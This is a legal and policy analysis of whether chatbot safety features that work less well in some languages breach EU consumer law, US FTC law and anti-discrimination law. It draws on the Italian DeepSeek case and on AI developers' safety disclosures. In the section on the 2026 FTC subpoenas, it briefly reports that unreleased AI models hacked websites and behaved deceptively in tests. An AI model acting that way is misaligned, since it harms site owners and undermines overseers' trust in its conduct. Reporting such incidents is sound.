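In 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot answered questions in Italian but showed its only warning about false answers in English. DeepSeek promised to add Italian warnings, and the authority closed the case without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The case was about what DeepSeek told its Italian users, not whether the chatbot worked less well in Italian. EU consumer law could also apply when a chatbot's safeguards are weaker in some languages, mainly through its ban on misleading omissions.

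### The complaint

Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), also enforces consumer law. It opened the case on 2 April 2025 against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. They didn't respond to its notice, so it published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June, according to AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), which sets out DeepSeek's commitments.

The case concerned "hallucinations", the inaccurate, misleading or invented answers that chatbots sometimes give. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), by Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, quotes the authority's opening letter. According to the letter, the only warning in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian and got an Italian answer. The homepage, registration page and login page had no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use acknowledged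 that answers could contain errors, but the terms were also only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find them.

The letter objected to the warning's vagueness as well as its language, so a literal Italian translation would probably not have satisfied the authority.

According to ECC-Net Italy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the authority also cited a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, to which DeepSeek replied, "Let's talk about something else." The final decision doesn't discuss this example. A ruling on it might have been useful for cases where a chatbot fails to refer a user in crisis to help, because that is also a failure to provide information.

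According to the final decision (AGCM, 2025), DeepSeek answered that no company knows how to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing warnings had informed users well enough. The company has no office outside China, offered the chatbot free and hadn't advertised it in Italy, apart from posting news on its own social media accounts. The authority pursued the case anyway, whereas in the American case over propane heaters the lack of Spanish marketing helped to defeat the claim. A Latvian regulator that followed the Italian approach could act against a vendor whose chatbot merely answers in Latvian.

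### What DeepSeek promised

Decision 31784 of 16 December 2025 made DeepSeek's commitments binding. DeepSeek must display a permanent banner below the box where users type, warning them in Italian that the content comes from AI and that they should always check it for inaccuracies. It must also put similar warnings on the registration page and in answers about sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance. It also agreed to translate its terms of use into Italian. The authority described this as the site's first adaptation for any individual country.

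DeepSeek also promised to reduce the number of false answers by filtering its training data, training the model further on specially written questions and answers, and giving it access to current information from authoritative sources. The authority considered the new warnings and translations enough to resolve its complaint, and welcomed the technical work as an extra.

That work doesn't have to benefit Italian users in particular. The authority expected it to reduce hallucinations on average, and none of the commitments sets a target for accuracy in Italian. DeepSeek could therefore keep its promise by improving only its Chinese and English answers. PPC Land (2026) points out that the company must report that it has taken the promised measures, but doesn't have to show that errors have fallen.

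DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments, which have no end date. If it breaks them, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated violations, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

The decision binds only DeepSeek, but GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, thinks it is a clear indication to other AI companies that the authority favours permanent warnings in the user's own language. However, the vendor in the standing example could add the same warnings in Latvian and still miss 30 of every 100 referrals. Users who read that answers may be inaccurate wouldn't learn that the chatbot recognises a crisis less often in Latvian than in English.

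### The Mistral and NOVA AI cases

The authority closed two similar cases in early 2026, one about Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, and one about NOVA AI, a Turkish company's app that gives users access to other developers' chatbots. All three cases ended without a finding of infringement, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

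The companies chose different ways of deciding who sees the Italian warning in the chat:

| Chatbot | Case opened | Case closed | When the Italian warning appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 April 2025 | 16 December 2025 | The user writes in Italian |
| Le Chat | 3 June 2025 | 17 February 2026 | The user's browser or app is set to Italian |
| NOVA AI (mobile app) | 30 May 2025 | 21 April 2026 | The user's internet address is in Italy |

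DeepSeek's method suits a safeguard best because it matches the warning to the language of the conversation. An Italian speaker in Paris whose phone is set to French would get DeepSeek's warning in Italian, but might not get an Italian warning under the other two methods.

Mistral argued that Italian consumer law didn't apply to Le Chat before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting the chatbot in Italy with the telecommunications company Iliad. According to AGCM (2026), Mistral said it had no Italian terms, which showed it hadn't been seeking Italian customers. On that reasoning, a vendor could avoid a country's consumer law by translating nothing, even if its chatbot wrote the language well. The authority accepted Mistral's commitments without ruling on this argument, so other companies can still make it. The argument wouldn't help the vendor in the standing example, which markets its chatbot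 in Latvian.

NOVA AI also agreed to explain that it only provides a single interface to several chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. So the authority was willing to pursue a company over answers from models built by other companies.

### Choosing a free chatbot

Consumer law applies to practices that may influence a commercial decision. Although the chatbot is free, the authority argued in its opening letter that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is such a decision. Without a proper warning, it argued, people would choose DeepSeek mistakenly believing that they could fully rely on its answers. They might then make further decisions about their health, money or legal problems based on that belief.

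The Italian rules come from the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005), which defines a "transactional decision" as a consumer's decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. Opening a free chatbot isn't obviously a decision of this kind.

However, the European Commission interprets the term broadly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* reports that, for the Commission, even entering a shop can count. Opening a chatbot is a reasonable digital equivalent. EU lawmakers have also recognised that many people provide personal data instead of paying for digital services. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) extended a separate law on consumer contracts to such services because they are so similar to paid ones.

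The authority's point about later decisions is weaker. Unlike a decision to buy shares on a chatbot's advice, a suicidal user's decision not to call a helpline does not concern a product. A regulator in the standing example should therefore focus on the user's choice to start using the chatbot or to keep paying for it.

### The dispute between the two regulators

Because DeepSeek operates online, the competition authority had to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. On 6 November 2025, AGCOM refused to give one. It argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine because it can gather material from the web and combine it into a single answer. It therefore considered the case to fall under the Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy.

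The competition authority compared DeepSeek with Google by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hello, how are you?") into both. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek thanked the user for asking and offered to chat. DeepSeek's web search was optional, and it could explain Pythagoras's theorem without using it.

The authority also objected to AGCOM's legal reasoning. Under the Digital Services Act, only an "intermediary" can be a search engine, and the authority limited that category to services that transmit, temporarily store or host information. AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek did any of these things. The Commission later designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which makes AGCOM's classification more plausible.

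But the competition authority's better argument was that the Digital Services Act leaves consumer law in force, even if DeepSeek is a search engine. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that rules for a particular sector displace the rules on unfair practices only if they impose incompatible obligations and leave companies no room for manoeuvre. Nothing in the Digital Services Act prevents DeepSeek from showing a warning in Italian. No court has ruled on the regulators' dispute, and AGCOM reserved the right to bring its own case.

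### Silence about a safety gap

Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, on misleading omissions, is the consumer rule that best fits a vendor's silence about weaker safeguards. A trader breaks it by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to lead to a transactional decision the consumer wouldn't otherwise make. Giving the information unclearly or unintelligibly also counts, which could include showing an English warning to someone who reads only Italian. The directive expressly covers digital services.

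A regulator would have to show that the 25-point difference in referrals is material. Under the directive, a product's main characteristics are material when a trader invites people to buy it, and examples of these include risks, fitness for purpose and the results expected from use. The vendor could reply that most people want a general chatbot for homework or recipes and wouldn't choose another because of a crisis feature they don't expect to need. Parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager might disagree. A survey of Latvian speakers could show how many would have chosen differently if they had known about the gap.

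The vendor couldn't play down the omission's effect by pointing to its English-speaking customers. When a company directs a practice at a particular group, the directive's test is how the practice affects the average member of that group, and advertising in Latvian is clearly aimed at Latvian speakers. A regulator might also argue that the vendor should have foreseen that people with mental health problems are especially vulnerable to this omission. The test would then be how the omission affects the average member of that smaller group.

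Courts or authorities can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. This matters if the vendor never tested its chatbot in Latvian and objects that it can't omit information it doesn't have. It could have obtained that information by sending a hundred test messages. The directive also holds traders to the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect in their field.

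If the vendor had claimed that its chatbot was equally safe in every language, the authorities could demand evidence and treat the claim as inaccurate if the vendor had none. This could reveal a lack of testing in Latvian, but the authorities can use this power only when a vendor has made a factual claim.

When national authorities act together against an infringement that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can also seek compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. But the directive protects consumers' economic interests and leaves product safety to other laws, so a trader might comply just by disclosing the gap.

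### After-sales service in another language

The European Union also lists practices that are always unfair, and point 8 concerns language. It applies when a trader promises consumers after-sales service and communicates with them before the sale in a language that isn't official in the member state where the trader is located. If the trader will provide that service only in another language, it must clearly disclose this before the sale. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the practice influenced anyone's decision.

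This rule can apply to digital services. For example, a vendor based in Ireland might sell chatbot subscriptions in Latvian and promise customer support, but have support staff who answer only in English. The vendor would break the rule unless it clearly told customers this before they subscribed.

Weaker crisis referrals are different because the referrals are part of the chatbot itself, not a service that follows the sale. The vendor in the standing example also provides them in Latvian 70 times in 100, so it doesn't offer them "only in another language". The argument would be somewhat stronger if the vendor had promised that trained staff would contact users in distress and those staff spoke only English, although the vendor could still say that this contact was part of the main service.

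The rule also has odd geographical limits. A company based in Latvia could sell in Latvian and provide support only in English without breaking the rule, because Latvian is an official language there. It is unclear how the wording applies to a vendor with no office in the EU, such as DeepSeek, because it isn't located in any member state. DeepSeek had also not promised Italians after-sales service in Italian. Consumers with a complaint in these cases would have to rely on the general ban on misleading omissions.

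### The rule on dual quality

Article 6(2)(c) of the directive more closely addresses selling a worse product under the same name. It forbids traders from marketing a good in one member state as identical to a good sold in others if its composition or characteristics differ significantly, unless legitimate and objective factors justify the difference. Lawmakers added this "dual quality" rule in 2019, after disputes over branded food that differed from country to country.

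The first difficulty is that the rule uses the word "good", while elsewhere the directive uses "product", which includes services. Lawmakers therefore seem to have left ordinary chatbots out. The European Commission also describes the rule as covering goods in the plan for its review.

A talking toy with a built-in chatbot might be covered. EU law on consumer sales includes digital services that are part of a physical product and that the product needs to work, according to legalblog.ie's *Consumer Goods Sale [EU]*. A court wouldn't have to use the same definition in a case about unfair practices, but it would be a sensible starting point. The rule could apply if a company sold the toy as identical in Ireland and Latvia but the version sold in Latvia had much weaker safeguards.

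Even then, the rule covers differences between countries, not between languages. The vendor in the standing example could offer the same chatbot in the same three languages in every member state. A Latvian speaker would get 70 referrals in 100 in both Riga and Dublin, and an English speaker would get 95 in either city, so the vendor could truthfully claim that its product doesn't vary by country.

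A regulator could still use the reasoning behind the rule. According to the preamble to the 2019 amendments, selling different goods as identical could already be misleading under the existing directive, and lawmakers wanted to make this clear. Selling a chatbot under one name and at one price but with weaker safeguards in Latvian might also be misleading. The vendor would object that lawmakers chose not to include services in the new rule, but that isn't decisive because the directive's general ban on misleading presentation already covers services.

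The preamble also mentions possible justifications, including the availability of raw materials. A vendor could fairly compare a shortage of Latvian training text to a shortage of raw materials, but it couldn't make that argument for Spanish, because Spanish text is plentiful. Authorities should also consider whether consumers can easily identify the difference, which someone who chats only in Latvian can't do.

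### What a user may reasonably expect

The European Union's Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), gives consumers rights against the supplier of a digital service that doesn't conform to the contract. It covers paid services and many that people use in exchange for personal data. Consumers can use these rights without proving that an advertisement misled them.

The service must match what the contract promises and meet an objective standard. Article 8, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 8 Objective requirements for conformity* (2019), requires the service to be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of the same type. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for such services and that the consumer may reasonably expect, given the company's public statements.

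The standing example depends largely on what counts as a service of the same type. A rate of 70 referrals in 100 may be well below normal for chatbots in general, but it might be typical for chatbots in Latvian, and the vendor would have a good defence if that were the comparison. Advertising in Latvian without mentioning any limits supports the broader comparison.

The test for disclosure is stricter here than under the rules on misleading omissions. A vendor can supply a service below the objective standard only if it specifically informs the consumer of the shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it when making the contract. A sentence in the terms of use wouldn't be enough. If a fault appears during a continuing subscription, the vendor also has the burden of proving that the service conformed.

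The user can first demand that the vendor correct the problem, which makes this one of the few consumer rules that could lead directly to better safeguards. If the vendor doesn't, a paying user can seek a lower price or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. If a court decided that the weaker safeguards reduced the value of a €20 monthly subscription by 10%, each user would get back €2 a month, too little to justify a lawsuit. But 50,000 Latvian subscribers would together get back €1.2 million a year, which might justify a joint claim by a consumer association under the EU's 2020 law on representative actions.

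Someone injured after a missed referral would need much more than a partial refund. The directive leaves compensation for harm to national law, as ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* explains. A finding that the chatbot fell short of what users could reasonably expect would support a claim for breach of contract, but it would not help prove causation.

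## What AI companies say about safety in other languages, and when it misleads

American consumer law could apply to a vendor that advertises its chatbot as safe in Spanish when its safeguards work less well in that language. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive and unfair practices, and it doesn't have to wait for an injury or prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. To bring a deception case, it would have to compare what the company told Spanish speakers with how the product performs in Spanish. AI companies have promised little about safety in particular languages and publish few results that outsiders could use to make that comparison.

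### The New Delhi commitments

Companies made their broadest promise about languages on 19 February 2026, when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The commitments are voluntary (Fortune, 2026). One of the two concerns data on how people use AI, and the other concerns testing in more languages.

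India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the testing aims "to ensure that AI works effectively across languages", but the companies agreed to much less. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), they will evaluate multilingual capabilities "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and remain free to choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. They will also work with local partners on tests for underrepresented languages. A company could arguably keep the main promise by testing one model's general knowledge in Hindi, without ever testing crisis referrals in Spanish or Latvian.

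The companies promised to publish their usage statistics by the next AI summit, but ThePrint mentions no such deadline for the language tests. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the pledge a "massive step forward" but want companies to publish detailed results regularly so that the pledge doesn't become a box-checking exercise.

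The FTC has often treated broken public promises, especially about privacy, as deceptive. This pledge would be hard to challenge on that basis because it is so easy to keep and few consumers have heard of it. It would matter more if a vendor cited it in Spanish advertisements as a sign that its chatbot was safe.

### Safety results in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in a system card, a long technical document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes tests with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Spanish and Latvian aren't on the list, although Anthropic offers Claude's menus in Spanish and tells users they can chat in any language.

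Anthropic combines its results for the seven languages. On claude.ai, its consumer service, 99.53% of Claude's answers to harmful requests were harmless. Without the system prompt used there, the figure was 94.67%.

These averages put an upper limit on the gap between languages. If Anthropic sent the same number of requests in each language and every failure occurred in one language, that language would score 100 − (7 × 0.47) = 96.7% on claude.ai and 100 − (7 × 5.33) = 62.7% without the system prompt. The real gaps are probably much smaller, but only the claude.ai average rules out a large one.

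The results for suicide and self-harm are closer to the standing example:

| Test | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages, harmless answers | 99.3% | 100% |
| Longer conversations, appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The model scored perfectly on single messages in all seven languages, so that test showed no difference between them. Longer conversations are more like those that preceded reported injuries, but the card's table of results for them doesn't name the languages. The 60% should also worry other companies that build chatbots on Claude, because they have to write their own system prompts. None of these figures measures how often the model makes referrals.

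Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5, which scored 90% in longer conversations on claude.ai. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful changes to the introductory section of the November card.

In the September card, that section includes the sentence "Output quality varies by language." A vendor that relied on such a sentence as a warning would have a weak defence. Anthropic's sentence is in English, on page 11 of a document of more than 200 pages, and it doesn't mention safeguards.

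Anthropic's scores by language for software developers come from a knowledge test, so they don't measure safety. They also exclude questions that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for each score.

In its safety overview, OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than an earlier model, without limiting the claim to any language. In a summary of the training data, OpenAI describes "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. These include Latvian, so OpenAI would find it harder to blame weak Latvian safeguards on a shortage of text. But "substantial" is imprecise, and a model can learn a language well without any safety training in it.

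OpenAI is more careful in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that other companies can use. OpenAI tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages and cautioned that the results "do not directly assess performance during content classification", which is the model's main purpose. A vendor that used the model to filter Spanish messages couldn't cite those scores as proof that the filter worked.

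### Whether the companies know about the gap

The industry's most candid statement of its view is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published on 7 July 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. The Forum writes that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and that, where it does, it covers only a few languages with plenty of text. The Forum cites the New Delhi commitments as recognition of the problem but reports no results under them.

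The brief is good evidence that the industry knew by July 2026 that safeguards could be weaker outside English, so a founding member could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the problem. But the brief doesn't show that any company knew how often its own chatbot missed a crisis in Spanish. It is mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and its remark about safety training may not apply equally to every member.

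A company's own research is good evidence of what it knows. The Decoder reports that Anthropic compared the values Claude expresses in different languages and found the most warmth in Hindi and more rigour in English and Russian. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* reports Anthropic's explanation that some languages had "far more data than others". Differences in tone aren't safety failures, but a company that can measure warmth in Hindi and Russian can also count how often its model refers users to crisis services in those languages.

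What a company knew matters most in a negligence case, where it helps to show that a reasonable company would have done more. In many American states, proof that a company knowingly disregarded a serious danger can also lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the company and deter similar conduct. The FTC doesn't need to prove knowledge to establish deception or unfairness, though it would usually want to.

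The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that companies report results by language "rather than collapsed into a single aggregate score", test the model and the finished product separately, and check automated graders in each language. These practices would make gaps visible. Anthropic's combined figures don't follow the first recommendation. The recommendations aren't binding and concern tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but a claimant could ask why a company would need less detailed results from tests about suicide.

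### The deception test

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. For an advertisement in Spanish, that is a reasonable Spanish speaker, who can't be expected to look for a correction in an English system card.

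The outcome for the vendor in the standing example depends on its exact words. These advertisements are invented, and the vendor publishes each of them in Spanish:

| Advertisement | Problem in Spanish | Case for deception |
|---|---|---|
| "AI you can feel good about" | Too vague to check | Weak |
| "Trained to guide people in crisis to help" | Literally true, but suggests that the training works well in Spanish | Arguable |
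| "Safety-tested before release" | Misleading if the vendor tested only in English | Strong |
| "Refers 95 in 100 people in crisis to a helpline" | True only in English | Very strong |

Many real statements resemble the second advertisement. Anthropic, for example, writes that it trains every Claude model to respond to distress with care and to point users towards human support when appropriate. This statement would mislead Spanish speakers only if Claude did this much less reliably in Spanish, and Anthropic's results in seven languages are not enough to tell whether it does.

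The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the vendor had tested only in English, it would have had no basis for claiming 95 referrals in 100 to Spanish speakers, even if the figure later turned out to be right. The FTC could make that argument without running its own tests in Spanish.

Materiality is fairly easy to show for a claim about crisis referrals, because the FTC generally presumes that claims about health and safety matter to consumers. Other safety claims may matter less to the person choosing a chatbot. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users. If those safeguards were weaker in Spanish, the main danger would be to the public, and few Spanish-speaking customers would have chosen a different chatbot had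 they known.

A vendor that never mentions safety is harder to accuse of deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spray out of the tank. It decided that the silence wasn't deceptive, partly because such accidents were rare. Missed referrals are far more common in the standing example, so the vendor couldn't rely on rarity in the same way, but unfairness would still be the safer argument against complete silence.

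Disclosing the gap would protect the vendor from most deception claims only if the notice was prominent and in Spanish. Under FTC policy, a clear disclosure required by an FTC rule or order should normally appear in the language of the advertisement.

### The unfairness test

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. This test doesn't depend on what the company said.

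The FTC can consider the injury to all users together, which makes causation easier to prove than in an individual's lawsuit. Suppose that 10,000 people in crisis write to the chatbot in Spanish in a year. At the Spanish rate, 3,000 get no referral, compared with 500 at the English rate. If one in 100 of the extra 2,500 missed referrals led to an injury that a referral would have prevented, the gap would cause 25 injuries. Perhaps none of those 25 people could prove that the gap caused their injury, but the FTC wouldn't have to identify them. It would need evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which tests of the chatbot can't provide.

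Users can't reasonably avoid a danger they don't know about. If the vendor told them, bilingual users could write in English, though they might not think to do so in a crisis. Users who speak only Spanish wouldn't have that option. A notice would therefore weaken, but not defeat, the FTC's argument that users couldn't reasonably avoid the harm.

Which benefits count depends on the practice the FTC challenges. If it objected to offering the chatbot in Spanish, the vendor could point to the benefits for everyone who uses it for work or study. If it objected to leaving the Spanish safeguards weaker, the vendor could point only to the money it saved and any resulting lower prices. That saving would be harder to defend for Spanish than for Latvian, where fixing the problem may cost more per user.

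A successful FTC case could lead to an order requiring the company to test its safeguards in every language it advertises, which would help users more than a small refund. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices, and consumers can't sue under the Act. They have to use state consumer laws, many of which also let state attorneys general sue.

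### The 2026 subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

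On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

None of these reports mentions language. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it is probably not mainly about weaker safeguards in Spanish. However, the public description comes from an unnamed source and is much shorter than the subpoenas.

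The documents could still reveal a language gap. The FTC has asked for marketing materials and safeguard records, and a deception case requires both. If the records include test results by language, FTC lawyers could compare them with what the company told Spanish speakers. If the company has no such results, the lawyers could ask what basis it had for its claims.

State attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent the subpoenas. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to Curi. If a court accepted that such general safety claims can be deceptive, a later claimant could argue that the same claims were even less true in Spanish.

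### Whether liability would drive vendors out of small languages

The main policy objection to liability is that it could lead vendors to stop serving speakers of small languages. Testing costs about the same in any language, but revenue varies widely. Suppose that testing and expected legal claims cost a vendor $500,000 a year for each language. If the vendor earns $50 million a year from Spanish subscriptions and $400,000 from Latvian ones, it will cover those costs for Spanish but save money by dropping Latvian.

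A company that drops Latvian might only delete it from its menus and advertisements. The chatbot could still answer in Latvian, and many of the same people would keep using it, with even less protection. Blocking the language would prevent this but would also take away a service that most Latvian speakers use without harm.

Liability for the gap itself might also lead vendors to stop publishing results. In an injury case, a table showing 70 referrals in 100 for Latvian would help every Latvian claimant, while a combined average would help very few. A law against misleading silence should lead to more disclosure, because a vendor that clearly publishes its Spanish result is harder to accuse of hiding it.

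The objection is stronger for Latvian than for Spanish. The cheapest way to reduce the danger is a clear notice in the user's language. When Italy's competition authority objected to DeepSeek's English warnings, the company added Italian ones and kept serving Italians. Latvian has far fewer speakers than Italian, but a notice would cost little in Latvian too.

Another option is to expect stronger safeguards in some languages than in others. The Frontier Model Forum proposes full coverage for high-priority languages, basic coverage for others, and a "minimum safety floor" with targeted research for low-resource languages. Spanish would almost certainly qualify for full coverage because it has many speakers. Latvian might get only the floor, whose contents the Forum doesn't specify. For crisis referrals, the floor could be a helpline number always visible in Latvian, so users would see it even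 when the chatbot failed to recognise a crisis.

The Forum also wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, because attackers can choose any language the model understands. A vendor that followed this advice would still have to test its safeguards in Latvian after removing Latvian from its menus, so dropping the language would save it less than the objection assumes.

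Lawmakers could also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. To qualify, a vendor might have to test its product in every language it advertises, publish the results for each language, reach a minimum score and tell users about any remaining gap. Without the minimum score, the rule could protect a vendor with a dangerous product as long as it had tested the product and disclosed the results.

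A narrower safe harbour would only stop claimants from using a vendor's published tests as proof of fault. Similarly, claimants in American courts generally can't cite a repair as proof that the product was defective before it. With this safe harbour, injured users would lose useful evidence and depend more on independent tests. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to protect against legal threats to outside researchers who test models in good faith. An independent group could then publish its own comparison of the languages, even if the vendor hadn't.

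## Whether weaker protection by language is unlawful discrimination

Weaker safeguards in one language can be unlawful discrimination, depending heavily on where the user lives. Some laws prohibit discrimination based on language, while others cover only ethnic or national origin. American law often requires proof that the company meant to treat people differently, which would be hard to find in the standing example. No court appears to have decided such a claim about a chatbot. The closest ruling is about a Finnish credit-scoring system that gave Finnish speakers fewer points because of their language.

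### The Finnish credit decision

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, who lived in a rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The credit company Svea Ekonomi refused him, although he had no record of missed payments. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company relied on a score based on his home area, sex, age and first language, and didn't look at his income. The scoring system awarded points based on how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers.

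The man complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal issued decision 216/2017 on 21 March 2018, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The tribunal ordered the company to stop the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but did not.

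Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the company openly used several protected characteristics together. The ruling therefore doesn't show how the tribunal would have decided a case about language alone, though the tribunal did consider language separately. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) quotes its view that scoring people by first language leads to "segregation on ethnic lines" without a compelling justification. People whose first language was neither Finnish nor Swedish were also at a disadvantage, which would have included Latvian speakers in Finland.

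Svea Ekonomi gave economic reasons for its scoring method, according to a statement by the Ombudsman published by Equinet. It also told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, that other lenders commonly used similar scoring. The tribunal accepted that a lender may check whether customers can repay, but not that it may judge a person solely by statistics about other people. A vendor that defended its chatbot by saying that competitors' chatbots are also weaker in Latvian would be offering much the same excuse as Svea Ekonomi.

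The chatbot case differs from the Svea Ekonomi case in two important ways. First, Svea Ekonomi's system deducted points because of the man's language, whereas the chatbot's weaker protection in Latvian is probably a by-product of how the vendor trained and tested it. Second, anyone could recalculate the man's score and see that he would have got the credit as a Swedish speaker, but a chatbot's answers vary, so the Latvian user can show only that they would have had an 83% chance of a referral in English.

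However, Finnish law doesn't require a deliberate deduction. The version of the *Non-discrimination Act* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 2014) that applied to the credit case also prohibits indirect discrimination by companies that offer services to the public. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. A table showing 95 referrals in English and 70 in Latvian might be enough to shift that burden. Victims can seek compensation in proportion to the seriousness of the discrimination, and the Act doesn't require physical injury. So a user who wrote in crisis, got no referral and came to no harm might have a claim in Finland, but would have none under the EU's product liability law.

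### Colorado's repealed definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of high-risk AI systems, and the businesses that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The bill defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on any of a list of traits, including "limited proficiency in the English language".

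The law would probably not have helped the chatbot's users. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It exempted technology that answers questions and makes referrals in ordinary language, as long as the technology's use policy banned discriminatory or harmful content and it played no substantial part in such a decision. The law would have fit much better with a claim about a hiring tool that wrongly rejected more people who applied in Latvian.

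Colorado lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes. On 9 April xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that a judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. xAI and Colorado's attorney general had agreed to this, so the judge didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

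Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

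The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and does not define algorithmic discrimination. It requires companies to tell people when automated technology helps make an important decision about them, and to explain the technology's role within 30 days if the outcome is unfavourable. People can then correct their data and ask for a human review. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC objects that the state gave up the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Without these assessments, a company has less reason to find out whether its product works badly in Spanish.

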